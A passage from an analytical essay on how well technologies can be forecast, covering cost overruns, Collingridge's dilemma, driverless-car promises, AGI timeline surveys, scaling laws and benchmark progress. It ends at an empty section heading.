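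Engineers learn about a missile by building and testing it, but they don't learn what weapons other people are working on. Even a perfect estimate of the Navaho missile's cost would not have warned anyone about competing weapons. Commercial products have the same problem. Communications satellites had excellent prospects until the 1980s, when optical fibre took much of their expected business.

Opposition can also prove a forecast wrong. Mokyr gives the example of Barthélemy Thimonnier, a French inventor of the sewing machine. Tailors feared his machines because they worked, and his neighbours burned down his workshop.

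### Collingridge's dilemma

A technology's social effects are also hard to predict early on, a problem the British academic David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it cheaply but don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, many people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

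The first half of this dilemma supports the claim that technologies become more predictable as they mature, since people learn more about a technology's effects as it spreads. However, much of this learning comes from observing effects rather than forecasting them. Officials who measure a city's smog can tell how cars have affected the air, but they may be no better at predicting how cars will change the suburbs.

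A technology that people can't easily change is more likely to stay the same, which makes it easier to forecast. People can also make a forecast come true by acting on it. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling describe what Collingridge called the "hedging circle". Electricity planners expect demand to grow, so they build extra power stations to be safe. Consumers respond to the larger supply by using more electricity. The forecast then looks accurate, but this is poor evidence that the planners understood demand.

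*Social Control of Technological Risks* objects that the dilemma rests on a mistaken assumption that a new technology's harms must also be new. Many harms come from flows of material and energy that scientists already understand. Someone who knows what fuel a new engine burns can predict much of what its exhaust will contain. On this view, harms are hard to foresee mainly when they work through an unfamiliar mechanism, when they depend on how people respond to the technology, or when the technology's capabilities are broad and poorly defined.

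The gases called CFCs, for example, caused harm through an unfamiliar mechanism. Manufacturers began using them in refrigerators around 1930 because they were neither poisonous nor flammable. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland did not show until 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. This fits the first half of the dilemma. The second half fits less well, because governments agreed in 1987 to cut production and later to end it, even though industry had relied on CFCs for decades.

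*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) points out that Collingridge himself criticised the dilemma and suggested ways to keep a technology controllable. He preferred technologies whose mistakes are quick and cheap to correct. Genus and Stirling list his warning signs of an inflexible technology: it takes a long time to build, comes in large units, needs a lot of capital and depends on specialised infrastructure. He applied them to nuclear power, among other cases.

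### Proven technologies with unpredictable costs

Nuclear power stations have supplied electricity since the 1950s, but the cost and construction time of a new one can still be hard to predict. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia were supposed to cost about $14 billion and be running by 2017. They started commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, at a total cost of about $35 billion. Finland's Olkiluoto 3 was due in 2009 for about €3 billion. It began regular production in 2023 and cost around €11 billion.

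Both projects used new reactor designs, so their technology was less mature than nuclear power as a whole. The builders also had little recent practice, because hardly anyone in the United States or western Europe had started building a reactor since the 1980s. An industry can lose experience, and a technology's stage of development doesn't show whether the experienced people are still working.

Bent Flyvbjerg has collected costs for thousands of large projects. The table gives some of his figures from *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), written with Dan Gardner. They exclude inflation and compare the final cost with the estimate at the time of the decision to build.

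| Type of project | Average cost overrun | Share of projects at least 50% over |
|---|---|---|
| Olympic Games | 157% | 76% |
| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 75% | 37% |
| Rail | 39% | 28% |
| Coal, oil and gas power stations | 16% | 14% |
| Roads | 16% | 11% |
| Wind power | 13% | 7% |
| Solar power | 1% | 2% |

The Olympic Games have the worst record in the table, although stadiums and swimming pools need no new science. Each host city usually has to organise the Games for the first time in decades, with a deadline it can't move. Coal and gas stations are large and complicated but have modest overruns. Neither technical novelty nor size explains the whole pattern.

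Flyvbjerg argues that costs are easier to control when a project repeats a small unit many times. Workers on a solar farm install the same panel thousands of times, so a mistake on the first hundred is cheap to fix, and they can avoid it on the rest. A nuclear plant is usually closer to a one-off, and its builders may discover a mistake only after pouring the concrete around it.

The figures don't isolate the effect of repetition, because solar builders have a shorter forecast horizon as well as more repetitive work. A solar farm often takes a year or two to build, while a nuclear plant may take more than ten. Repetition also doesn't guarantee lower costs. South Korea built a few standard reactor designs many times and reported falling construction costs, but costs rose in France despite a similar policy.

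A planner who budgets for the average nuclear overrun of 120% will probably set aside far too much or far too little. Among the 55% of nuclear projects that went at least 50% over budget, the average overrun was 204%. This implies that the other 45% went over by only about 17% on average.

### Driverless cars

In October 2015 Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, sent a blind man through Austin, Texas, alone in a car with no steering wheel or pedals. By then the technology was at roughly TRL 6 or 7, meaning a prototype worked in realistic conditions. Several carmakers then promised products within about five years.

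On 1 July 2016 BMW, the chipmaker Intel and the vision-system company Mobileye promised to bring fully automated driving into series production by 2021 (BMW Group, 2016). On 16 August Ford (2016) announced that it intended to have a high-volume self-driving car working as a taxi in 2021. The car would be "level 4", meaning that it would drive itself within set limits without needing a person to take over. Durbin (2016) reported in *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021* that the car would have no steering wheel or pedals and that sales to consumers would come later. In October Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017.

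All three missed their dates. BMW's new electric car arrived in 2021, but it still needed an attentive driver. In 2022 Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, which was developing their driverless systems, and Ford said that profitable driverless cars on a large scale were still a long way off.

Yet Waymo had opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020. A forecast that driverless taxis would exist by 2021 would have been right, and the judges who scored the military forecasts for 2020 would have given it full marks. Ford's forecast was wrong because it promised high volume. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports that Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 by 2026. Large-scale service came too late even under the rule that lets a five-year forecast miss by a year and a half,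 and it came from a different company.

The carmakers had reasons to sound confident because they wanted to impress investors and recruit engineers. They also lacked information that only wide use could provide. Road crashes kill about 1.09 Americans per 100 million miles driven. If a driverless car were exactly as dangerous, the chance of no deaths in *n* million miles would be exp(−0.0109*n*), which falls to 5% at about 275 million miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock published this calculation at RAND in 2016, when Google's cars had driven about 2 million miles.

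Waymo reached nearly that distance a decade later, with 271.3 million miles travelled without a driver by the end of June 2026, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Less serious crashes are common enough to measure much sooner. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. These are the company's own figures, but a gap that large over so many miles is unlikely to be chance.

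*Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that Waymo was serving 14 American cities by September 2026. The company gave 1.53 million driverless rides in California that month, a record after a slow summer. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) adds that its cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger. Driving that many empty miles could make the service unprofitable even if the cars are safe.

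Unusual conditions still cause trouble for driverless cars. Waymo stopped service in San Antonio for about five months after some of its cars drove onto flooded roads and got stuck, according to Mynet's *Tesla'dan sürücüsüz ulaşımda yeni adım! Bir şehir daha eklendi* (2026). In November 2026 California banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Sega's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) reports that three of the cars had entered a construction zone, and that Waymo then limited freeway rides in every market that offered them. Extending the trend in weekly rides could not have predicted that decision.

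Tesla started a taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a human monitor in each car, and removed the monitors there in January 2026. By December the service also covered seven other cities in Texas and Florida, while Tesla's cars in the San Francisco area still had drivers. The company claimed 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari could not establish whether this included supervised driving (*Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). Tesla had reported nearly 2 million unsupervised miles by the end of September.

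Tesla now says that customers' cars may drive without supervision from the second quarter of 2027. According to UA.News' *Tesla names Q2 2027 timeline for unsupervised FSD in US* (2026), this will apply only to cars that join Tesla's taxi network, in areas where its taxis already run. Keeping this promise would be little evidence that Tesla had become better at forecasting, because the promise covers much less than Musk's 2016 promise and was made less than a year ahead.

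## Whether artificial intelligence has a settled scientific basis

Premise 4 begins with the claim that AI lacks known principles. The principles relevant to forecasting capabilities would form a theory for predicting, from a system's design and planned training, what the finished system will be able to do.

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through long chains of simple arithmetic. The output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large model has billions of them. During training, a computer measures the network's error on examples, changes every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. A language model, for instance, learns to predict the next piece of a text.

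In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers can write down every step of this process and record every number, so nothing in it is hidden. The difficulty is that the parts interact in very complicated ways. Drexler and Jones disagreed on a similar question, whether knowing the laws that govern each part of a machine is enough to predict the machine's behavior.

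Simon and colleagues want a theory that starts from first principles, makes numerical predictions that experiments can check, and has clearly stated limits. They think one is emerging and call it "learning mechanics". But they write that training and applying large models "remains more alchemy than science". They are theorists arguing for the prospects of their own field, so they have little reason to exaggerate how much is still unknown.

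Even a complete learning mechanics might not predict capabilities, just as understanding atoms does not let physicists predict which students will pass an exam. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. They place mechanistic interpretability between the two, since it tries to identify the mechanisms inside trained networks, as biology does for organisms.

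### Steam engines and aircraft at a similar stage

Boulton and Watt built a business on steam engines before anyone had a theory of heat engines. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) uses Watt to argue that AI is following a normal course. It claims that practice has to come before theory in complex systems and may stay ahead of it permanently. In 1948 Claude Shannon was measuring how predictable the next letter of a text is, but no theory before 2020 predicted that training a machine to continue text would lead to reasoning and conversation.

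This argument gives good reason to think companies can build AI without a theory, but little reason to think they can forecast how it will develop. If engineers can discover what works only by trying it, as the paper claims, premise 4 becomes more plausible. The steam engine is also weak evidence that theory will permanently lag behind practice, since thermodynamics eventually explained how it worked. Simon and colleagues use the same example to argue that a theory of deep learning will follow.

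Aircraft designers had more theory by the time airlines became a large business in the 1930s. Ludwig Prandtl had published a theory of wings at the end of the First World War, which designers could use to estimate lift and some of the drag. They could not calculate turbulent flow, so they also relied on tests. In 1933 the American government's aeronautics laboratory published measurements of 78 related wing sections. Its engineers had tested small models in compressed air because they knew from theory that this would make the air flow around them much as it flows around a full-sized wing. They could therefore apply a result from a small model to a large aircraft even when they couldn't calculate it.

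Buyers of steam engines and aircraft cared about a few quantities, such as coal burned, speed, range and load. But people use a single language model to write software, summarise contracts and prove theorems, and its developers don't list all the tasks in advance. A theory of AI capabilities would have to cover far more than a theory of wings does.

*Automation Without Understanding* (2026) argues that AI is still pre-scientific. Researchers have no systematic theory of how large networks form concepts, why some capabilities appear abruptly, or which kinds of reasoning will emerge at a given size. They do understand some small networks. In one case, they trained a network to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock, and found that it represented the numbers as angles on a circle. But they worked this out only after the network was trained, and a forecaster needs to know what a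 network will learn before training.

### What theory can predict so far

Theorists have had more success with the training process. One result concerns the learning rate, *η*, which sets how far the parameters move at each step. Suppose the error near its lowest point is shaped like a bowl, ½*hx*², where *x* is the distance from the bottom and *h* is the curvature. The slope is *hx*, so one training step changes *x* to

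*x* − *ηhx* = (1 − *ηh*)*x*.

If *η* is 0.1 and *h* is 15, each step multiplies *x* by −0.5, so training overshoots the bottom but ends up closer to it. If *h* is 25, each step multiplies *x* by −1.5 and training moves further away. The boundary is *h* = 2/*η*, which is 20 here.

Real networks have a much more complicated error surface, but they show the same boundary. Simon and colleagues describe experiments in which the largest curvature rose during training until it reached about 2/*η* and then stayed near it. Theorists have since explained why training doesn't break down there, and their predictions of the parameters' path closely match experiments. The explanation is most complete for training that uses all the data at every step. Developers of large models use small batches and more elaborate update rules, which theorists understand less well.

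Another result saves developers money. The best learning rate normally changes as a network gets wider, and finding it by trial and error on a very large network is expensive. Theorists worked out how to rescale the settings so that the best rate stays nearly the same as the width changes. Developers can then find it on a small network and use it on a large one, much as aircraft engineers used wind-tunnel models. The theory strictly applies only to infinitely wide networks and doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at practical sizes.

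Theory is weaker on how quickly training error falls as developers add data, parameters and computing power. The error follows regular curves called scaling laws, but researchers have had to measure how steep the curves are. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) claim the first theory that predicts this steepness for modern language models trained on real text, when the amount of data is the limiting factor. They measure how quickly the statistical link between two pieces of text fades with distance, and how much easier the next piece is to predict when more of the preceding text is known. Their formula, which has no adjustable numbers, closely matched the results of training two kinds of model on two collections of text.

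That result is impressive, but the test was narrow. Simon and colleagues cite it as progress but still conclude that no theory reliably predicts how steep the curves will be across realistic settings. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) derived similar curves for a toy model that predicts each piece of text from only the one before it. The curves also fit real text closely, but Enoch and Dohmatob describe first-principles explanations as "limited even in simple settings".

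None of these results predicts whether a model will be able to keep a company's accounts. Simon and colleagues list ten open problems they expect the field to solve within a decade, and predicting which tasks a model will be able to do isn't among them. The first half of premise 4 is therefore true of capabilities, though researchers have useful principles for training.

### Armstrong and Sotala on failed predictions

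Long before large language models existed, people argued that AI was unusually hard to forecast. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala examined 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, using the midpoint for a range, the year given a 50% chance, or the median answer for a survey.

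Armstrong and Sotala expected experts to be bad at predicting human-level AI because people develop good judgment when they get quick feedback, and nobody had ever seen a human-level AI arrive. The predictions commonly differed by fifty years. Of the 62 they classed as expert predictions, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and these showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts predicted no better than non-experts. They also rejected a popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

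Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts contained an error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the data had no column recording who was an expert. The column they used seems to have recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than, say, a model or an argument. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks, therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error, and Armstrong redid the comparison.

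| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in over 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differed, although each was small. The people trying to build general AI were among the most optimistic, perhaps because optimists are more likely to choose that work.

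The resemblance to failed predictions is also weaker evidence than it looks. A prediction made in 1970 could have failed by 2012 only if it gave a date within 42 years, so the failed predictions exclude longer-range ones. Published predictions may also overrepresent optimists. When Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the early 1970s, most thought human-level AI was more than forty years away, but a survey counts as only one prediction under Armstrong's rules. The finding least affected by these problems is that the predicted dates varied widely.

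*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five cases in depth. One is the 1956 Dartmouth conference, whose organisers hoped ten scientists could make a significant advance in one summer. Another is the criticism of AI by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who compared the field to alchemy in a 1965 paper for RAND. Although the organisers were leading experts and Dreyfus was an outsider, he judged more accurately how far the methods of the time would go.

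### Whether copying a brain would be easier to forecast

Armstrong and Sotala distinguished progress that comes from work and money, which they called "grind", from progress that needs unexpected ideas, which they called "insight". They thought people could predict grind fairly well, since even video games usually come out reasonably close to schedule. Mathematicians, by contrast, seldom predict when someone will prove a famous conjecture. Anyone whose forecast treats AI as grind therefore has to show that no new insight is necessary.

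Whole brain emulation means scanning a human brain in great detail and simulating it on a computer. In *Whole brain emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) argued that, unlike AI, it could probably be achieved by extending existing technologies. Engineers would need better microscopes, better software for tracing nerve cells and faster computers, but they might not need to know how intelligence works, just as someone can photocopy a book in a language they can't read.

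Researchers trying to simulate a brain still need to know which details to copy. In 1986 biologists published the wiring of a roundworm's nervous system, which has only 302 nerve cells, and forty years later nobody has a simulation that reproduces everything the worm does. The wiring diagram doesn't show how strongly each connection acts or how chemicals change its effect. How much detail a simulation needs is a scientific question, and the answer greatly affects when a brain simulation will be possible. Suppose estimates of the computing power required span a factor of 1,000, or about ten doublings. If affordable computing power doubles every two years, the date is uncertain by about twenty years, even when the trend is perfectly steady.

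AI that doesn't copy a brain has since advanced much faster than brain emulation. A more predictable route isn't necessarily quicker, so anyone predicting when human-level AI will arrive can't study only the predictable one.

### Forecasts made since 2023

Forecasts still differ by decades, though they often predict different events. Most concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting other events. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives separate forecasts by Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland for an "automated coder". They define its arrival as the point at which an AI company would rather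 lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers that the research group AI Impacts ran in 2023. The table also includes the central dates shown in July 2026 on Metaculus, a website where members of the public make forecasts.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Central date |
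|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo) | April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Project (Lifland) | April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute (superforecasters) | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agree that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
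| Forecasting Research Institute (experts) | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agree that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every possible task | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | All occupations can be fully automated | 2116 |

Different definitions explain some of the gap. The institute's AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. An automated coder has to replace people in only one occupation. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the Metaculus definition of general AI is harder to meet in that it requires skill with robots, but easier in that it doesn't require the ability to carry out long projects or reach new scientific insights.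 A system could therefore meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

The institute's median date of 2050 is conditional on most of the panel agreeing that AGI exists before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Multiplying 80% by 50% gives about a 40% chance by 2050. The experts' upper quartile was 2065, so the same calculation gives 60% by then, and the overall chance passes 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from two questions.

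AI Futures Project instead makes its forecasts conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, states this assumption and acknowledges that it was previously unclear. If governments slowed AI development, the automated coder could arrive years after 2028 without proving the forecast wrong.

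Question wording has a surprisingly large effect on forecasts. A machine that outperformed humans at every possible task could do every occupation, so the last date in the table should be no later than the one above it, yet *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* puts it 69 years later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted mainly by language models and checked by its human authors, attributes the later date partly to the time businesses need to adopt the technology. But the question was when occupations would be *automatable*, which doesn't require anyone to automate them. The researchers surveyed probably pictured different things when thinking about tasks and about jobs. The review also reports that different framings of the same definition can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

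Some of the disagreement remains even when forecasters are predicting similar events. Halstead thinks it quite unlikely that more than five years will pass between an automated coder and AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If that is right and the coder arrives around 2030, AI close to the institute's definition of AGI would exist by about 2035, fifteen years before its experts' median date. Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and use the same data often reach very different conclusions.

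In a simple model in the August update, small differences in judgment move the forecast date for the automated coder by a year or more. The model tracks how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies, and assumes that this number minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a speed-up of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months, and a speed-up of 20 when the automated coder arrives. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. If the speed-up in August was 1.2 instead, the date moves to about May 2029. If it was 2 but the doubling time is 10 months, the date is early 2030. Kokotajlo based his estimates partly on surveys of AI company employees, who may overestimate how much AI helps them.

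Forecasters also change their minds. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) notes that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. The 2023 AI Impacts survey put the date when machines would outperform humans at every task at 2047, 13 years earlier than the 2022 survey had. That date may already be out of date, since AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which announces a 2024 survey, has "sooner than we thought" in its headline. However, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median date of 2040 to 2050 for high-level machine intelligence, close to what the institute's experts expected in 2026 for AGI.

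### Why disagreement does not rule out good forecasts

Suppose one forecaster expects AGI in 2030, with a standard deviation of 3 years, and another expects it in 2050, with a standard deviation of 10. A reader who trusts them equally should average their forecasts. The central date is 2040, and the variance is the average of their own variances plus the variance between their dates:

(3² + 10²)/2 + 10² = 154.5.

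The standard deviation is about 12 years, larger than either forecaster's, and nearly two-thirds of the variance comes from their disagreement. This measures the reader's uncertainty about whom to believe. One forecaster may still have good reasons for a narrow range.

Agreement among forecasters also does not show that they are skilled. All the solar cost projections that Way and colleagues collected were too pessimistic. A better test is to score each forecaster on many questions, but Sarma and colleagues say that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed for this. Some early predicted dates for human-level AI have passed, so the people who gave them were too optimistic, but those who were too pessimistic can't be identified until it arrives.

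Forecasters can build a track record much sooner on questions about the next year or two than on the date of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that its median expert substantially underestimated recent progress on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems. Someone who predicts such results well may still be wrong about when AGI will arrive, but would have shown some skill at forecasting AI without a settled theory.

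## How forecasts of AI capabilities have fared

People have forecast battery prices reasonably well by extending a trend that no theory explains. AI developers and outside researchers have tried the same approach with AI capabilities, and enough of their forecasts have come due to compare them with what happened. This comparison helps test the claim in Premise 4 that nobody can forecast AI capabilities with confidence because AI lacks settled principles.

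### Extrapolating training error

Forecasts have been most accurate for the error a language model makes in training, known as its loss. The loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the piece of text that actually comes next. With computing power as the only input, the scaling law for the loss can take the form

*L*(*C*) = *a* *C*ᵇ + *c*.

*C* is the computing power, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants that researchers fit to the results of small models. The exponent *b* is negative, so the first term shrinks as *C* grows. The constant *c* is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power, because text is partly unpredictable.

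Suppose a company plans a large model and first trains three small ones, using a hundred-millionth, a millionth and a ten-thousandth of the large model's computing power. Their losses, in invented numbers, are 2.6, 1.8 and 1.4. The loss fell by 0.8 and then by 0.4, so each hundredfold increase in computing power brings half as much improvement as the one before. Two more increases should lower the loss by 0.2 and then 0.1, which gives a forecast of 1.1 for the large model. The lowest possible loss, *c*, is 1.0 in this example. A forecaster who left out *c* and assumed the loss would keep falling by the same percentage as in the last step would predict about 0.85, which no model could reach.

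OpenAI used this formula to forecast the final loss of its GPT-4 model. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted the formula to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run, and the final loss was very close to the forecast. However, OpenAI assessed its own forecast and published it only after it had succeeded. It had also trained the small models by the same methods as GPT-4, so it was forecasting a much larger version of a tested design, as aircraft engineers did with wind-tunnel models. The result is therefore little evidence of how well anyone could forecast a model built in a new way.

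### From training error to useful work

People who buy AI want it to complete tasks, and a model's success rate on a task can change much faster than its loss. Suppose a task has *n* steps, the model gets each step right independently with probability *p*, and any mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is then *p*ⁿ.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
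| 0.90 | 35% | 0.003% | Practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A researcher who tested only the 100-step task would see the success rate rise from almost zero to 37% and then to 90%. Measuring accuracy per step could have made all three results predictable, but only with a precise forecast of that accuracy. If the forecast is 99% per step and the actual accuracy is 98%, the success rate on the 100-step task is 13% instead of 37%. This calculation also fits real tasks less well, because a model can sometimes correct its mistakes.

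OpenAI tried to forecast a capability directly, using HumanEval, a test of short programming problems. OpenAI sorted all but the 15 hardest problems into six groups by difficulty and registered its forecasts before GPT-4 finished training. The forecasts were accurate for most of the groups, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. The method needed a measurable success rate from each small model, so it covered only problems that every small model solved at least once in many attempts. It can therefore forecast only abilities that small models already have in a weak form.

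OpenAI also reported a task, Hindsight Neglect, on which extrapolating from earlier models would have given the wrong forecast. The task tests whether a model can judge a bet by the odds at the time instead of by how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 did much better than they had.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which models below a certain size did no better than chance, while larger ones did far better. They argued that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models.

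Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps came largely from the way researchers scored the tests. When models add two large numbers, for example, their scores can jump if only a completely correct sum earns credit, but rise gradually if each correct digit counts. In one large collection of tests, they found that more than 92% of the supposedly sudden abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

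This is a good explanation of many of the jumps, and it gives forecasters something to measure while success is still close to zero. The jumps still matter, since a customer may have no use for a sum with four correct digits out of five. The explanation also doesn't cover every case. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites later work in which some abilities still appeared abruptly after researchers changed the measure.

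Schaeffer's group identified a difficulty specific to multiple-choice tests in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). Whether a model picks the correct answer depends on the probability it gives each wrong answer as well as the correct one. Suppose it gives the correct answer a probability of 30%. It picks that answer if it gives the three wrong ones 25%, 25% and 20%, but picks a wrong one if it gives them 50%, 10% and 10%. A forecaster who correctly predicted the 30% would still not know whether the model would answer correctly.

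### Predicting scores on particular tasks

Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to find out how common irregular progress is. Performance improved smoothly enough to fit a simple formula based on training loss on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, performance jumped, fell, rose and then fell, varied erratically, or showed no trend.

The results also depended on details that might seem unimportant to a forecaster. Changing the text used to measure the loss could change which of two training datasets appeared better. Scores on one test of common sense followed a clean trend in one team's experiments and an irregular one in another's. Some failures had a simpler cause. In one study, scores on a reading test seemed to follow no trend because the models were too similar, but a wider range of models revealed a trend. Lourie and colleagues think better techniques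 may eventually overcome these difficulties.

Average scores over many tasks are easier to predict than scores on individual tasks because independent errors partly cancel, as they do in estimates of a machine's total cost. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) cites David Owen's finding that scores on two broad collections of tests follow an S-shaped curve that researchers can extrapolate. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), Owen forecast scores with ten times as much computing power. His average error was 6 percentage points for one collection as a whole but 18 points for individual tasks.

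Newer methods have done better without using more theory. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts a model's later scores from its earlier scores and its losses on individual pieces of text. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped formula, and it also worked on kinds of model that were not in its training data. The average could still hide large failures, since errors of 1 point on 64 tasks and 34 points on the other two would give nearly the same average. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) adds the amount of text a model is given to the formula, and reports that the extended formula holds over a thousandfold range of training computing power.

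*AI #197*, by the blogger Zvi, reports that in December 2026 OpenAI published the perplexity of its underlying models, a measure calculated from the loss, and suggested that people use it to track progress. Perplexity may well be the most predictable quantity available. But a government that wants to know when a model will be able to break into a power company's computers would still have to work out how perplexity relates to that ability.

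### A steady index and sudden scores

The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score was 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by 14 or 15 points a year since 2024. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, it rose at a rate of about 16 points a year.

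Adding 15 points a year to GPT-5's score gives a forecast of about 166 for September 2026, which was almost exactly right. Epoch found that growth was about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. A forecaster who extended that earlier rate from GPT-4 would have expected about 153 for September 2026, a score that was actually reached about a year sooner.

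Scores on individual benchmarks have moved much more abruptly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle environments whose rules the player has to discover, and people can solve all of them. The best AI score was 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, 30% in July and 62.7% in September. On the day of the 62.7% score, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory, so a forecast of "90% by October" would have been right only if the judges accepted that software.

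FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of mathematics problems hard enough to challenge researchers. The best AI score on it rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. The two scores are not strictly comparable because Epoch, which runs the test, corrected it in between and reduced it from 50 problems to 43. The correction addressed errors in 42% of problems across all FrontierMath tiers, but it probably explains at most a small part of the rise.

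Benchmark scores can jump like this even when the index rises steadily. Suppose that over a year, the index rises by 15 points and a benchmark score rises from 5% to 95% along a symmetrical S-shaped curve, passing 50% after six months. A forecaster who knows the index trend perfectly but expects the benchmark score to rise six months too early will predict 50% when the real score is 5%. That forecast looks like a complete failure, although a six-month error would be excellent for most technology forecasts.

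Many experts have expected AI capabilities to arrive years later than they did. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked domain experts and superforecasters when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The median answer was 2030 among the experts and 2035 among the superforecasters, but an AI reached that standard in July 2025. On average, the experts had given an 8.6% chance that this would happen by then, and the superforecasters 2.3%. In a later study by the institute, most experts thought AI would not match a leading team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test until after 2030. When the institute had the test run, it found that a model released in April 2025 already did.

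Some forecasts have also been too optimistic. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted that by that summer AI would score 85% on SWE-bench, a test that asks models to fix faults in real software. According to a comment in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the best score rose from about 64% at publication to about 75% in August, which is about half the predicted gain.

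### A year of METR's time horizon

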